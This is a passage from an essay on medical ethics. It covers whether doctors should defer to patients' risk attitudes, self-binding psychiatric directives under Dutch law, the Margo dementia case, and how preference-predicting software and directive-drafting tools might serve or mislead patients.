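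value = worst + r(p) × (best − worst)

where p is the probability of the better result. The person is sure of getting at least the worst result, and r(p) is the weight she gives to her chance of doing better. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 75% chance has a weight of only 0.75² = 0.5625, so withholding the drug is worth 0 + 0.5625 × 10 = 5.625. Since the drug is worth 7, this patient should have it. For options with more than two results, the calculation starts from the worst and adds each improvement, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

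A patient who uses p² need not be pessimistic. She can agree with her doctor that the chance of the disabling disease is 25% and still care more about what would happen to her if she had it. Buchak thinks many attitudes to risk are rational, including ones that favour it.

| Risk function | Weight of a 75% chance | Value of withholding | Value of the drug | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p² | 0.56 | 5.6 | 7 | Drug |
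| r(p) = p^1.5 | 0.65 | 6.5 | 7 | Drug |
| r(p) = p | 0.75 | 7.5 | 7 | Withhold |
| r(p) = √p | 0.87 | 8.7 | 7 | Withhold |

Suppose the cautious patient has always chosen by r(p) = p² but endorses r(p) = p. Her habits favour the drug, but the attitude she endorses favours going without it. A program fitted to her past decisions would predict that she'd take the drug. If her doctors treated that prediction as a recommendation, they would give her the drug.

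The table also shows that the choice depends on how much bolder she wished she were. If she wanted to move only from p² to p^1.5, the drug would still be the better option. Withholding it becomes better only when the weight she gives to a 75% chance exceeds 0.70. A remark like "I wish I were braver" is not enough to settle the choice, because it doesn't specify how much braver.

A program could also misdescribe her timidity as a tolerance for side effects, which she has no wish to change. If its developers assumed that everyone maximises expected utility, they could explain her preference for the drug by supposing that she values life with its side effects at 8 instead of 7. Buchak points out that someone's preferences among enough different gambles can separate her utilities, probabilities and risk function. But those preferences would identify the risk function she uses, not the one she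 would like to use.

### Is a risk attitude something to defer to?

In Buchak's theory, risk attitudes are part of how a person pursues what she wants, rather than desires. Makins sees that this threatens his argument, because doctors do not have to copy every feature of how their patients make decisions, such as agonising for weeks or writing lists of pros and cons. He replies that people can have desires about their risk attitudes even if the attitudes are not desires. In an interview quoted in Weiss Goitiandia's *Should Doctors Take More Risks When Treating Risk-Seeking Patients?*, he adds that medicine presents people with unusually concrete options, so their attitudes to risk seem connected to what they want from those options.

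*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (Thoma, 2022) illustrates the dispute with a choice between two treatments. The first will certainly shorten your life by two years. The second has a 10% chance of shortening it by eighteen years and otherwise does not shorten it, so the average loss is 1.8 years. You would have chosen the first, but your doctor chooses the second and you lose no years. You got everything you wanted if your risk attitude was only a way of pursuing more years of life. But if you valued safety for itself, the doctor deprived you of something even though the gamble paid off.

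Thoma concludes that the usual arguments for deference extend to risk attitudes if people value safety or risk for itself, but that the case for deference is doubtful if the attitudes are merely instrumental. For example, someone might have an instrumental habit of always picking the left-hand of two identical lettuces, but a person choosing for her does not wrong her by picking the other one. Risk attitudes may matter more than such a habit, perhaps because they are part of a person's character. But Thoma observes that a cautious person might still like or tolerate a more daring representative.

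Doctors who don't defer to the patient's risk attitude must use another, often their own. Nebout, Cavillon and Ventelou (2018), in *Comparing GPs' risk attitudes for their own health and for their patients'*, asked 1,568 French general practitioners to rate their willingness to take risks on an 11-point scale. The doctors were less willing to take risks with their patients' health than with their own. The philosopher Luc Bovens thinks such caution can be reasonable, because a person who decides for someone else is responsible if things go badly. Buchak replies that the doctor would also be taking away the patient's chance of a good result, which needs a justification if the patient wanted to take that chance. Her reply seems right when the doctor knows the patient's wishes, because a doctor's discomfort at a bad outcome is not a reason for the patient to give up a chance she values.

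### Wanting an attitude one does not have

*Higher-order desires, risk attitudes and respect for autonomy* (Kelley, 2023) distinguishes patients who endorse their own risk attitude from patients who endorse one they lack. Kelley accepts that autonomy and beneficence may support deferring to patients who endorse their own caution, but thinks it less clear that these principles support deferring to patients who only wish they had a different risk attitude. Both of Makins's counterexamples involve people with such a wish.

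One reason for doubt is that the patient's wish may be about her own character. If she admires courage and wants to be someone who faces danger, her doctors cannot satisfy that wish by choosing a risky treatment while she is unconscious, because she would run the risk without having been brave. If instead she thinks that risky treatments are usually worth it and that her fear stops her from acting on this belief, doctors who choose the risky treatment give her what her fear would have kept her from choosing. Makins's conclusion fits this second patient much better.

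Her wish might also concern a long series of decisions instead of any single one. Buchak notes that repeating a gamble many times makes the overall result likely to be close to the average. Suppose a patient who uses p² faced the drug decision thirty times, and the values of the outcomes were added together. Taking the drug every time would be worth 210, and going without it every time about 212. So although she would choose the drug in any single decision, she would go without it if she could settle all thirty together. She might well look back over her life and say she should have taken more risks, and still be right to want the drug on this one occasion.

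What the patient wanted others to do would also matter. A person can wish to be bolder and still prefer that strangers be careful with her body, just as Thoma's cautious person may want a daring representative. Makins's principle treats a higher-order preference about her own attitude as a procedural preference about how doctors should choose for her. The two often coincide, as the cautious patient's request for her sister's help suggests they did in her case, but a doctor who can ask should ask about both.

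Makins's reply, *Defending deference* (2023), groups the criticisms under two themes: whether his view defers to patients too much or too little, and how doctors could find out what patients endorse. On the first, he describes a familiar tension. A theory that ties well-being or autonomy too closely to people's actual preferences has to accept preferences that seem obviously bad for them. Deferring only to endorsed attitudes avoids some of those cases. But the further a theory moves from what people actually choose, the easier it becomes for a doctor to override a patient by appealing to what she "really" wants.

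### Patients who have never thought about it

Many people have never asked themselves whether they approve of their own attitude to risk. If doctors should defer only to attitudes that patients endorse, a doctor would seem to have no reason to follow the lifelong caution of a man who has never asked himself that question. A principle meant to prevent paternalism would then protect only unusually reflective patients, and doctors could decide for the rest based on their own views of what a sensible person would risk.

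Makins can avoid this result by adopting a weaker rule, that doctors should follow the attitude a patient shows unless there is good evidence that she disapproves of it. Both of his counterexamples support this rule as strongly as they support his own. Under it, the unreflective man gets the cautious treatment he would have chosen, and the patient who disliked her caution does not. Doctors would also have less to do, because they would need to look for signs of disapproval but not establish every patient's considered view of risk.

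The regress objection to Frankfurt also applies to Makins. A patient may want to be bolder but wish she didn't have that desire, which suggests that she hasn't settled her view. Her doctors would then lack good evidence that she disowned her caution, so under the weaker rule they should follow that caution. They would not need to look for fourth- or fifth-order attitudes, which most patients don't have.

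It is harder to answer the practical objection that doctors may be unable to find out which risk attitude a patient endorses. *On the elusiveness of higher-order risk attitudes* (Debrabander, 2023) observes that Makins presents the extension of deference as something doctors could do, on the assumption that they can reliably trace patients' attitudes. Makins supports this assumption by pointing to financial planning, management consultancy and public policy, where people already measure risk attitudes. But most of those methods involve asking people which risks they would take, and a patient who wishes she were bolder could answer every such question accurately without revealing that wish. An unconscious patient cannot answer at all, and if she was embarrassed by her timidity, she may have told nobody about the wish.

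How certain doctors need to be depends on what they would lose by being wrong. In the drug example, if the patient endorses p², giving her the drug is better by 7 − 5.625 = 1.375. If she endorses r(p) = p, withholding it is better by 7.5 − 7 = 0.5. Let q be the probability that she endorses r(p) = p. Averaging over the two possibilities, the doctors should withhold the drug only if

0.5q > 1.375(1 − q)

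which means that q must be above about 73%. A single remark about bravery would probably not make them that confident, but a request for help in resisting her own refusals might. The calculation assumes that they can compare the two gains directly and average them. A doctor who thought it worse to impose an unwanted risk than to withhold a wanted one would require still stronger evidence.

### Illness and unreasonable attitudes

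Smith (2023), in *When uncertainty is a symptom*, argues that the evidence leaves it unclear whether, and how far, the risk attitudes of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) are irrational. This complicates what seems at first to be an ideal case for Makins. Many people with OCD judge their own precautions to be excessive, as the over-cautious patient does. If someone with OCD asks for a fourth scan and also says that her demand for scans is a symptom, a doctor who must later decide for her has some reason not to order more.

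A patient who seems averse to risk may instead be averse to not knowing the odds. She might refuse a treatment when nobody can say how likely it is to fail, but accept it once she hears that the chance is 10%. Her doctors could help her by giving her that number, and she would not need a bolder risk function. When they choose for her, they should not infer from her earlier refusals that she dislikes known risks.

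Mental illness can also affect what a patient endorses. During a severe depression, a man may approve of taking a dangerous treatment because he does not care whether he survives, and he may say so calmly and consistently. Doctors who followed his endorsed attitude would be acting on an effect of his depression. Wellesley and Tumilty (2023), in *Autonomy requires more curiosity and less deference to risk*, think that considering patients' lower- and higher-order risk preferences is ethically fraught in mental health care. They worry that doctors could defer to patients instead of inquiring more fully into what they want, and they prefer an account of autonomy based on relationships. In this example, a doctor would learn more by asking the man why he approves of taking the risk than by only recording that he does.

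In another commentary that PhilArchive summarises, Supriya Subramani argues that any account of risk attitudes in medicine is incomplete without emotions. This complicates the contrast between a patient's habits and her reflective view. Fear may make her overlook a treatment's benefits, but it may also help her vividly imagine a complication she had considered only in the abstract. A doctor therefore should not assume that the attitude she endorses without emotion is more accurate.

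In *What about the reasonableness of patients' risk attitudes?*, Ghinea (2023) objects that medicine is not purely about satisfying preferences, and that an objective measure of health might count against what a patient wants. Ghinea agrees that preferences should guide clinical decisions but denies that doctors should try to decide as if they were the patient. Makins leaves open whether doctors should defer to a patient's irrational preferences. Buchak allows that some risk attitudes may be too extreme to be reasonable but thinks the acceptable range is wide.

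It is hard to say where that range ends. A patient with r(p) = p⁴⁰ would give a 99% chance a weight of about 0.67, so she would choose the drug's side effects over a 1% risk of the disabling disease. Many people would call that excessive, but many also accept a lot of inconvenience to avoid small risks of disaster. It seems reasonable to follow an extreme attitude if the patient understood the odds and stood by it. It also seems reasonable to require more evidence before exposing her to an extreme risk than before protecting her from one.

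Doctors also choose from a limited set of treatments. Sarela (2023), in *Deference to patients' risk attitudes is contingent on medical norms*, treats Makins's question as being about which treatments a doctor should offer, since British doctors have a professional and legal duty to share decisions with patients who can take part. Even if a patient endorsed being bold, a surgeon would not have to offer an operation that no competent surgeon would perform. And while the cautious patient has the capacity to decide, her doctor may remind her that she wanted to be bolder but must respect her decision if she still refuses.

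### What a clinician could ask

Doctors can find out much more if they ask before a patient loses capacity. Buchak suggests several methods for trials of possible HIV cures, where volunteers may accept large risks for a small chance of benefit. Researchers could ask a volunteer which trade-offs he would accept, ask his doctor or spouse how cautious he is, or observe him making simple choices. They could also ask him to list the risks he took in the past year and whether he stands by them. Only his answer to this last question would distinguish the foolhardy gambler from one who endorses his own risk-taking.

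The questions should be about health, because people's attitudes to risk differ from one area of life to another. The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT), a widely used questionnaire, originally left out medical risks. Butler, Rosman and colleagues (2012) developed a set of medical questions for it in *A medical risk attitude subscale for DOSPERT*. *Novel assessment of risk tolerance in acute healthcare settings*, a 2025 questionnaire study, found that patients, carers and staff could take part in structured discussions of risk and make decisions based on them. They generally tolerated less risk with health than with money. Older people tended to take a more all-or-nothing approach to health risks than younger people.

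The 2025 study measured people's tolerance for risk, not whether they endorse it. It recommends that future work record people's reasons for their decisions more formally, which would help connect tolerance to endorsement. A patient who refuses out of panic gives a doctor more reason to suspect that she does not endorse her caution than one who refuses because she has young children to look after.

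In the drug example, a doctor could first ask, "How likely would the harmless condition have to be before you would go without the drug?" A patient who uses p² would say at least 84%, since 0.84² × 10 is about 7. One who maximises expected utility would say 70%. The doctor could then ask what answer she would like to be able to give. If she says 84% to the first question and 70% to the second, he knows that the difference matters, because at the actual chance of 75% she would take the drug by her first answer but go without it by her second.

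He should then ask which of the two numbers she wants her doctors to use if she cannot decide. She might choose 84% after all, because she wants to overcome her fear herself but does not want anyone else to gamble with her life. It would also help to ask why, and to repeat the questions some weeks later, since a patient who has just read about a miraculous recovery may be briefly enthusiastic about risk. Buchak adds that the doctor should check for framing effects. If the patient's answer changes with the wording, he can show her both versions and ask which she thinks is the right way to look at the decision.

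### Unknown and changing attitudes

Most unconscious patients will not have answered such questions. Thoma reports that when nobody knows a patient's risk attitude, Buchak would use the most cautious reasonable one, because no reasonable person could fault a decision-maker for it. That rule would probably favour the drug. Buchak (2026) has since connected the problem with how to distribute benefits and burdens among people, in a conference talk that covers both known and unknown risk attitudes. Zhou (2026), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, defends deferring to a patient's attitude when it is known. When it is unknown and similar decisions rarely arise, Zhou would let the decision-maker choose among risk attitudes if the decision affects few people, but would require caution if it affects many. For decisions that arise frequently, Zhou would require maximising expected utility.

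These rules suit different situations. A doctor with one unconscious patient may reasonably be cautious if he knows nothing about her, while a hospital that makes thousands of similar decisions can expect better average results by maximizing expected utility. But the hospital's policy can still go against the wishes of a patient whose sister could have told the hospital which risks she wanted to take.

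Treatment can also change a patient's attitude to risk. *What to do when a transformative experience might change your attitudes to risk* (2023) describes an unconscious patient who has a 25% chance of one ailment and a 75% chance of another. Treatment 1 is worth 10 against the less likely ailment and 7 against the more likely one. Treatment 2 is worth 2 and 10 respectively. Her current risk function is p², which makes Treatment 1 worth about 7.2 and Treatment 2 worth 6.5. But if Treatment 1 yields only 7, she will become risk-neutral and compare the treatments by expected utility, which is 7.75 for Treatment 1 and 8 for Treatment 2. If the doctor follows her present attitude and gives Treatment 1, there is therefore a 75% chance that she will later think the doctor should have chosen Treatment 2.

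He could try to minimise her justified complaints instead. If he chooses Treatment 1 and she becomes risk-neutral, she can complain that she is 3 units worse off than with Treatment 2. If he chooses Treatment 2 and she has the less likely ailment, she can complain that she is 8 units worse off. To compare these complaints he has to weigh them by likelihood, which again requires a risk attitude. If he is risk-neutral, the expected complaint is 2.25 for Treatment 1 and 2 for Treatment 2, so he should choose Treatment 2. With p², the figures are about 2.8 and 3.5, so he should choose Treatment 1.

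Asking the patient which risk attitude she endorses would settle the matter if the treatment would not change her answer. She might tell her doctors beforehand to follow her present caution even if a disappointing result later makes her regret it. But the same result could change what she endorses as well as what she would choose, and she would then disagree with her own instruction.

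## Advance instructions to override one's later wishes

The patient in that example did not foresee disagreeing with her own instruction, but some psychiatric patients write instructions because they expect to disagree with them later. In a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, someone consents in advance to hospital admission and treatment that she expects to refuse when she needs them. She says which future wish she wants others not to act on, so her doctors don't have to infer from her choices that she disowns it. They still have to decide whether her earlier statement should override what she tells them now.

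### How a self-binding directive works

The Netherlands has had legal provisions for these directives since 2008, and very few other countries have any. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) describes the Dutch rules. A person making a directive must be at least 16 and have decision-making capacity, which an independent doctor assesses. She writes the directive with the professional who treats her, specifying the circumstances in which she wants compulsory treatment, the treatment she wants, the longest it may last and the conditions for ending it.

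Suppose Hannah, a teacher with bipolar disorder, has had six manic episodes in ten years. In most she gave away large sums of money, and each time she refused medication at first but was later glad that doctors had insisted. While she is well, she and her psychiatrist write instructions for the next episode. If she sleeps less than four hours a night for three nights in a row and starts making large gifts, she is to go into hospital for up to six weeks and take a particular drug, whatever she says then.

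When the signs appear, Hannah's sister or nurse can alert the clinic, but the directive alone does not allow anyone to treat her by force. A public prosecutor has to apply to a judge. According to the Dutch government's *Memorie van toelichting Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*, a draft memorandum on reforming the law, the judge checks whether her situation meets the general criteria for compulsory care, whether the circumstances she described have arisen, and whether the treatment she listed can avert serious harm. Nauta and Meynen (2025) explain in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* that the general criteria are a mental disorder, a resulting risk of harm, and the lack of any milder or voluntary alternative. If the judge agrees, staff may give Hannah the listed treatment over her objections. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* adds that she cannot revoke the directive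 in the circumstances for which she wrote it.

Dutch law gives a psychiatric patient less protection if she uses an advance directive to refuse treatment than if she agrees in advance with her doctors. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* points out that doctors can override such a refusal if she poses a risk of harm and meets the criteria for compulsory care.

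The procedure is also slow. Scholten and colleagues report that authorisation can take more than four weeks, by which time Hannah could have given away everything she owns. The government concedes in its memorandum that the law does not fully set out the procedure, and that clinicians often apply for an ordinary authorisation or an emergency order to be safe, even though the patient hoped to avoid an emergency order. The draft bill would let staff start the listed treatment once the application is in, and a judge would rule within three working days. But the change does not seem imminent, because the bill is not in *Wetgeving in te dienen bij de Tweede Kamer*, a list of health bills the Dutch government planned to send to parliament between the second quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027.

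Germany and England have no equivalent. German advance directives are binding, but a patient cannot use one to set her own conditions for forced treatment. In England and Wales, a patient can ask in writing to be assessed for compulsory admission when certain symptoms appear, but two doctors and a specialist social worker must still agree that admission is necessary.

Few Dutch patients have written a self-binding directive. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven patients who had one, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. A psychologist described a patient who had asked for medication as soon as possible because waiting for it could double the length of her hospital stays. Another patient valued her directive because doctors could admit her before she became a danger to anyone, a point she said she never reached. Her account is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's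 statement that the judge also applies the general criteria, unless judges interpret "risk of harm" broadly.

### What people with bipolar disorder think of them

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of why patients want or reject such directives. In 2017 the charity Bipolar UK sent an online survey to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed it. The charity asked them whether it was a good idea to state that they want their care plan respected even if they no longer agree with it during an episode. Of these respondents, 719 (77%) said definitely or probably yes, 120 (13%) had no view either way and 90 (10%) said no.

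Gergel and colleagues then analysed written reasons from 565 of the respondents. Of the 463 in favour, 411 (89%) said illness distorts their thinking. Only 58 mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk. Of the 65 against, about half raised practical worries, for example that they might change their minds and forget to update the document. Twenty-six said their thinking could be valid while they were ill, and 26 objected that such directives were disrespectful or violated their rights. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," and claimed a right to make bad decisions.

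Support was slightly higher among respondents who had experienced compulsory detention (165 of 193, or 85%) than among the rest.

The survey probably overstates support. The response rate was under 6%, even counting carers, and people who answer a long questionnaire about planning for illness may be unusually keen on planning. The question opened with the claim that some people think such statements are a good idea, and it did not mention force. Van Melle and colleagues give a more cautious figure from the same survey, reporting that 69% would want a self-binding clause in their own directive. According to *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier report on the survey, a fifth of the sample would have liked to refuse all medication in advance, so some people would use advance documents to prevent treatment.

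One respondent who supported self-binding described suicidal plans that return with every episode, and wrote that at those times "I am convinced they are my true desires." When ill, this person both wants to die and endorses that desire. Because the patient endorses their wishes in both states, a doctor needs some other reason to prefer the wish the patient expressed when well.

### A refusal in mania

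Three patients show how much that reason depends on the circumstances. Hannah is now manic and refuses the drug she asked for earlier. Leah, who has anorexia, refuses the feeding she once requested. Margo has dementia and seems content, but in her directive she refused treatment that would save her life.

| | Hannah | Leah | Margo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had she experienced the later state when she wrote the directive? | Six times | For years | Never |
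| Is she likely to return to her earlier view? | Yes, within weeks | Perhaps | No |
| What could she lose if doctors are wrong to follow it? | Weeks of freedom | Weeks or months of freedom | Her life |

Hannah's directive has the best claim to be followed. She knows what mania is like, and she predicted this refusal and told her doctors to discount it. They also know that she came to approve of treatment in six earlier episodes. If they are wrong to treat her this time, she will soon be well enough to tell them so and revoke the directive.

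The main difficulty is deciding when to apply the directive. Most respondents in Gergel's survey seem to have assumed that doctors would override them only after they had lost capacity. But early treatment is one of the main attractions of a directive, and at the first signs of mania Hannah may still be able to understand and weigh the decision. Some scholars would let doctors follow the directive even then, while others would give priority to her long-term values or treat capacity as a matter of degree. If doctors wait until she has clearly lost capacity, she could lose her savings, but if they act sooner, they force treatment on someone who can still decide for herself, which Scholten and colleagues consider impermissible.

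A well-chosen trigger would reduce the problem without removing it. Suppose that over ten years Hannah has slept badly for three nights running on ten occasions. Six were the start of a manic episode, and the other four had ordinary causes, such as a deadline. A trigger based on poor sleep alone would catch all six episodes and raise four false alarms. If she also made large gifts at the start of five of the episodes and on one of the other four occasions, requiring both signs would catch five episodes, miss one and raise one false alarm. Hannah is the best person to say, while she is well, which mistake she would mind more.

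A directive can also be out of date. One respondent in the survey opposed self-binding because they found mania happy and productive, and depression far more damaging. If Hannah came to share this view during a year of good health and told her sister, her next refusal would reflect a change of mind that began before the episode. Her doctors should then take it much more seriously than a refusal that appears only with the symptoms. If one person in ten changed their mind each year and nobody updated their directive, about 41% of directives (1 − 0.9⁵) would be out of date after five years. Two of the patients van Melle and colleagues interviewed had held their directives for 12 years or more, and participants in the study listed too little review as a risk.

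### A patient who identifies with her illness

Leah is twenty-four and has had anorexia since she was thirteen. She says anorexia is who she is and that she does not want to stop wanting to be thin. The psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and her colleagues heard similar things when they interviewed ten young women and girls with anorexia in the early 2000s. Several described the illness as part of their identity, although they generally understood its dangers and did well on a standard test of capacity.

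Frankfurt's theory is of little help to doctors here. Leah wants to be moved by her desire to be thin. If she also has no interest in changing, she is wholehearted by his later standard. Watson's theory is no more helpful if thinness has become one of her values.

Theories that look at how someone came to endorse a desire are more helpful here, because starvation affects the mind. When the physiologist Ancel Keys put healthy men on a semi-starvation diet in Minnesota during the Second World War, they became obsessed with food, irritable and withdrawn. Some of Leah's certainty may therefore be an effect of her low weight, which would be a specific reason to discount it. But hunger did not generally make Keys's volunteers value being thin, so it probably does not explain everything she endorses.

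Suppose that at twenty-two, after eight months at a healthy weight, Leah signed a statement asking doctors to feed her by tube if her weight fell below a certain level. That would be a good reason to follow it, because she had lived as an adult both underweight and at a healthy weight and had time to compare the two. The statement would be much weaker evidence of her considered wishes if she had signed it four weeks into a hospital stay, when agreeing with the staff was the quickest way home. An earlier wish is not always more reflective than a later one. Scholten and colleagues list undue influence among the problems that patients and professionals raised.

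If Leah never signed anything, doctors have no adult view from before the illness. They could describe a healthy Leah and call her the real one, but they would largely be making her up. They may still have good reason to feed her, because she could die of a condition from which many people recover. That reason concerns her welfare, and perhaps her capacity to decide, so they should not present it as following her deeper wishes.

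Many patients are less settled than Leah. Someone who says "I wish I wanted to get better" has a second-order desire, but she may not yet want a desire for recovery to determine what she does. She could give her wish some influence through a directive that asks staff to keep offering meals and to argue with her before she goes home, but does not authorise force.

### The contented patient with dementia

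In 1991, a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, painted much the same picture each day, and was one of the happiest people he had met. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin) asks what doctors should do if such a woman had signed a directive years earlier refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had Alzheimer's. For example, she might now have pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

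Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests from critical interests. People have an experiential interest in experiences they enjoy, such as eating a good sandwich, which matter only because of how they feel. They have a critical interest in what they believe makes a life good as a whole, such as being close to their children or doing worthwhile work, and they think they would be making a mistake if they did not care about these things. Critical interests are close to what Watson calls values, and they can include an interest in how one's life ends.

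Dworkin gives two reasons for following the directive. The first is autonomy, which he sees as the capacity to shape one's life according to one's own character and convictions. Margo has lost this capacity, so the decision she made while she had it carries an authority that her present wishes lack. The second is her own good. She believed that years of dementia would spoil her life as a whole, and Dworkin argues that her critical interests outlast her memory of them. He allows that people might have other reasons for refusing to let her die, but he thinks they would be violating her autonomy.

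The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubts that most people think of their lives as stories that need a fitting end, since many take each day as it comes. She adds that people who write directives know little about how dementia feels, and may expect to be miserable when they will be content. Unlike other patients, Margo cannot revise her decision when she finds out what it is like. Dresser would therefore give priority to the interests of Margo as she is now, enjoying her life. Elsewhere she has questioned whether severe dementia leaves enough psychological continuity for the patient to be the same person who wrote the directive.

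Her point about ignorance is the strongest of these, and it explains much of the difference between Margo and Hannah. Hannah was writing about a state she had been in six times. A directive that only says "I would hate to live like that" may rest on a mistake about what that life would be like. But some people have nursed a parent through dementia and know that patients can be cheerful. If one of them writes, "Do not treat me even if I seem happy", she has anticipated the objection, as Hannah anticipated her own refusal.

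In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questions an assumption Dworkin makes about Margo by arguing that people with Alzheimer's can keep the capacity to value after they have lost the capacity to plan or to remember their lives as a whole. On her account, people value something when they think it would be a mistake or a loss to stop caring about it, and they often take pride in living up to it. This does not require a view of one's entire life. One of her examples is a man who took pride in helping a psychologist with his research and thought the other activities at his day centre were a waste of time. He could not have organised the project, but others could help him act on what he cared about.

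If a patient still values things, she has critical interests now, and Dworkin's reasons for deferring to her earlier self also apply to her present self. Doctors should then find out how Margo feels about her painting. If she is proud of it and minds when someone throws a picture away, she may have new values and not just be happy. If she enjoys it only as she enjoys the sandwiches, Jaworska's argument gives doctors no reason to set the directive aside.

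In that second case, Margo resembles Frankfurt's wanton, who has desires but no view about them. She would neither endorse nor disown her wish to go on as she is. Her pleasure is good for her whether or not she can reflect on it, so it seems wrong to follow the directive merely because she doesn't endorse that wish. Yet if contentment always overrode a directive, nobody could use one to avoid ending their life in contented dementia, which some people dread most. It seems reasonable to require very clear instructions before withholding a simple cure from someone who enjoys her life, and to accept less clear ones before withholding a treatment that would frighten or hurt her.

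### Which period a model should learn from

A program that predicts what a patient wants has to learn from some period of her life. Suppose Hannah's records show that she accepted 38 of the 40 offers of medication that doctors made when she was well, and refused 18 of the 20 they made when she was manic. The table shows a simple model's predicted chance that she would accept medication if she were manic tonight.

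| What the model uses | Predicted chance that she accepts |
|---|---|
| All 60 offers, without her state of health | 67% |
| Only offers during mania | 10% |
| Only offers when she was well | 95% |

The second model best predicts what Hannah will say tonight, but it is the worst guide to what she asked for in her directive, because it has learned the wish she wrote the directive to override. A developer who adds information about her symptoms to make the predictions more accurate will move the output closer to that wish.

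Training only on the periods when Hannah was well fixes this, but the model could then miss a real change in her values. If she had come to value her manic episodes last year, while healthy, a model trained on earlier records would still output 95%. Its output would support forcing a drug on someone who had thought about it and decided against it. A model trained mostly on old emails could make the same mistake about a woman who wrote at sixty that she would rather die than live in a nursing home, but who at seventy-five, with mild dementia, tells her daughter that she has come to like being looked after.

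Developers cannot use accuracy to decide which period should count, since a model of each period may be accurate about that period. They could instead label each item with its date and the patient's state of health, show separate predictions for different periods, and flag any disagreement. They could also check whether a change in the patient's wishes began while the patient was well and how long it lasted. A surrogate would then have to ask whether the patient was ill, was misinformed, or had simply grown older and changed their mind.

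### Deliberate statements and accurate predictions

Funer and Hempeler argue that even a highly accurate prediction is a worse basis for a decision than a statement the patient made deliberately. Their first reason is that a statement is direct evidence of a preference the patient formed, while a prediction is an inference about what she probably prefers. Their second is that advance directives are, in a phrase they quote from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, "performative, not merely evidentiary". A person who writes a directive makes a decision and authorises others to carry it out, which a prediction does not do.

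The first reason does not always hold. A vague form from fifteen years ago may be weaker evidence than a good prediction based on last month's letters. The second reason is more important, especially for self-binding. A program might correctly predict that Hannah, if well, would ask doctors to treat her by force. But without a directive, she has not given them permission, and few people would think a prediction of consent justifies holding her down.

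Defenders of prediction reply that most people leave no statement at all. Funer and Hempeler themselves cite a study in which only about one in three American adults had completed any advance directive. Documents for mental health care are rarer still. According to the Dutch government's memorandum, judges authorised compulsory care in 15,239 cases in 2022, and patients used their own plan for avoiding it in only 856 of them, or about 6%. Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may help when there is no explicit guidance, but they object that developers put so much effort into prediction when they could help more people write down their wishes. They cite the ethicist Heidi Mertes's argument that making a personalised predictor accurate enough may take more work than helping people to complete directives.

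In advance care planning, patients work out their goals and values for future treatment with health professionals. Funer and Hempeler concede that many programmes have had low uptake and have prompted little reflection. They hope software will help by storing directives where hospitals can find them, pointing out contradictions and simulating future situations. One app, DiAD, takes users through scenarios with different qualities of life before they record their wishes. However, reviewers found that planning apps in the United States were limited in quality and scope.

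England is trying a less automated approach. Section 44 of the *Mental Health Act 2025* will require health bodies to offer information about advance choice documents and to help anyone they consider suitable to write one. These documents state what someone wants if she later needs psychiatric care and lacks capacity. The published text lists the section as not yet in force. The Royal College of Psychiatrists explains in *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) that clinicians will have to consider the documents, but patients will have no statutory right to one. The documents are not self-binding, although a patient can use one to ask for early admission.

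*Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when a mental health trust in south London began offering these documents ahead of the law. The trust recruited and trained senior professionals to help patients write them, and 77 patients had done so by the time of the report. Patients found the process empowering but doubted that staff would find and honour the documents in a crisis. Staff said large caseloads left them too little time. Earlier trials suggest that such documents can reduce detentions by up to a quarter, but Namasaba and colleagues do not yet report whether detentions have fallen in their trust.

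### Drafts for the patient to correct

A model could save some of that time by writing a first draft. It might detect from Hannah's records that her sleep usually shortens five days before she loses control of her spending, and suggest a trigger she had not thought of. Funer and Hempeler describe a similar idea for resuscitation, in which a program shows a healthy person what percentage of people like her would want to be resuscitated if the chance of survival were above 30%. She can then accept the prediction, change it or reject it.

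The danger is that she signs whatever appears on the screen. Funer and Hempeler warn that such tools may steer people towards particular choices, oversimplify trade-offs or invent medical facts. Researchers could measure the steering by randomly assigning people a draft that requests resuscitation or one that refuses it. Suppose 90% of people given the first draft sign it unchanged, and 70% of those given the second do. If the two groups are alike, at least 90 + 70 − 100 = 60% of people would sign whichever draft they were given. Doctors could then learn very little from a signature. Carrera and her colleagues found something similar when they offered gym members contracts to exercise more and contracts to exercise less.

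Asking people what they want before showing them a draft would probably help, as would having someone talk through the most serious clauses with them. Developers could also record what people change. A draft based on a patient's past behaviour describes how she has usually chosen, so if she crosses out an accurate line, she may be disowning the preference it describes.
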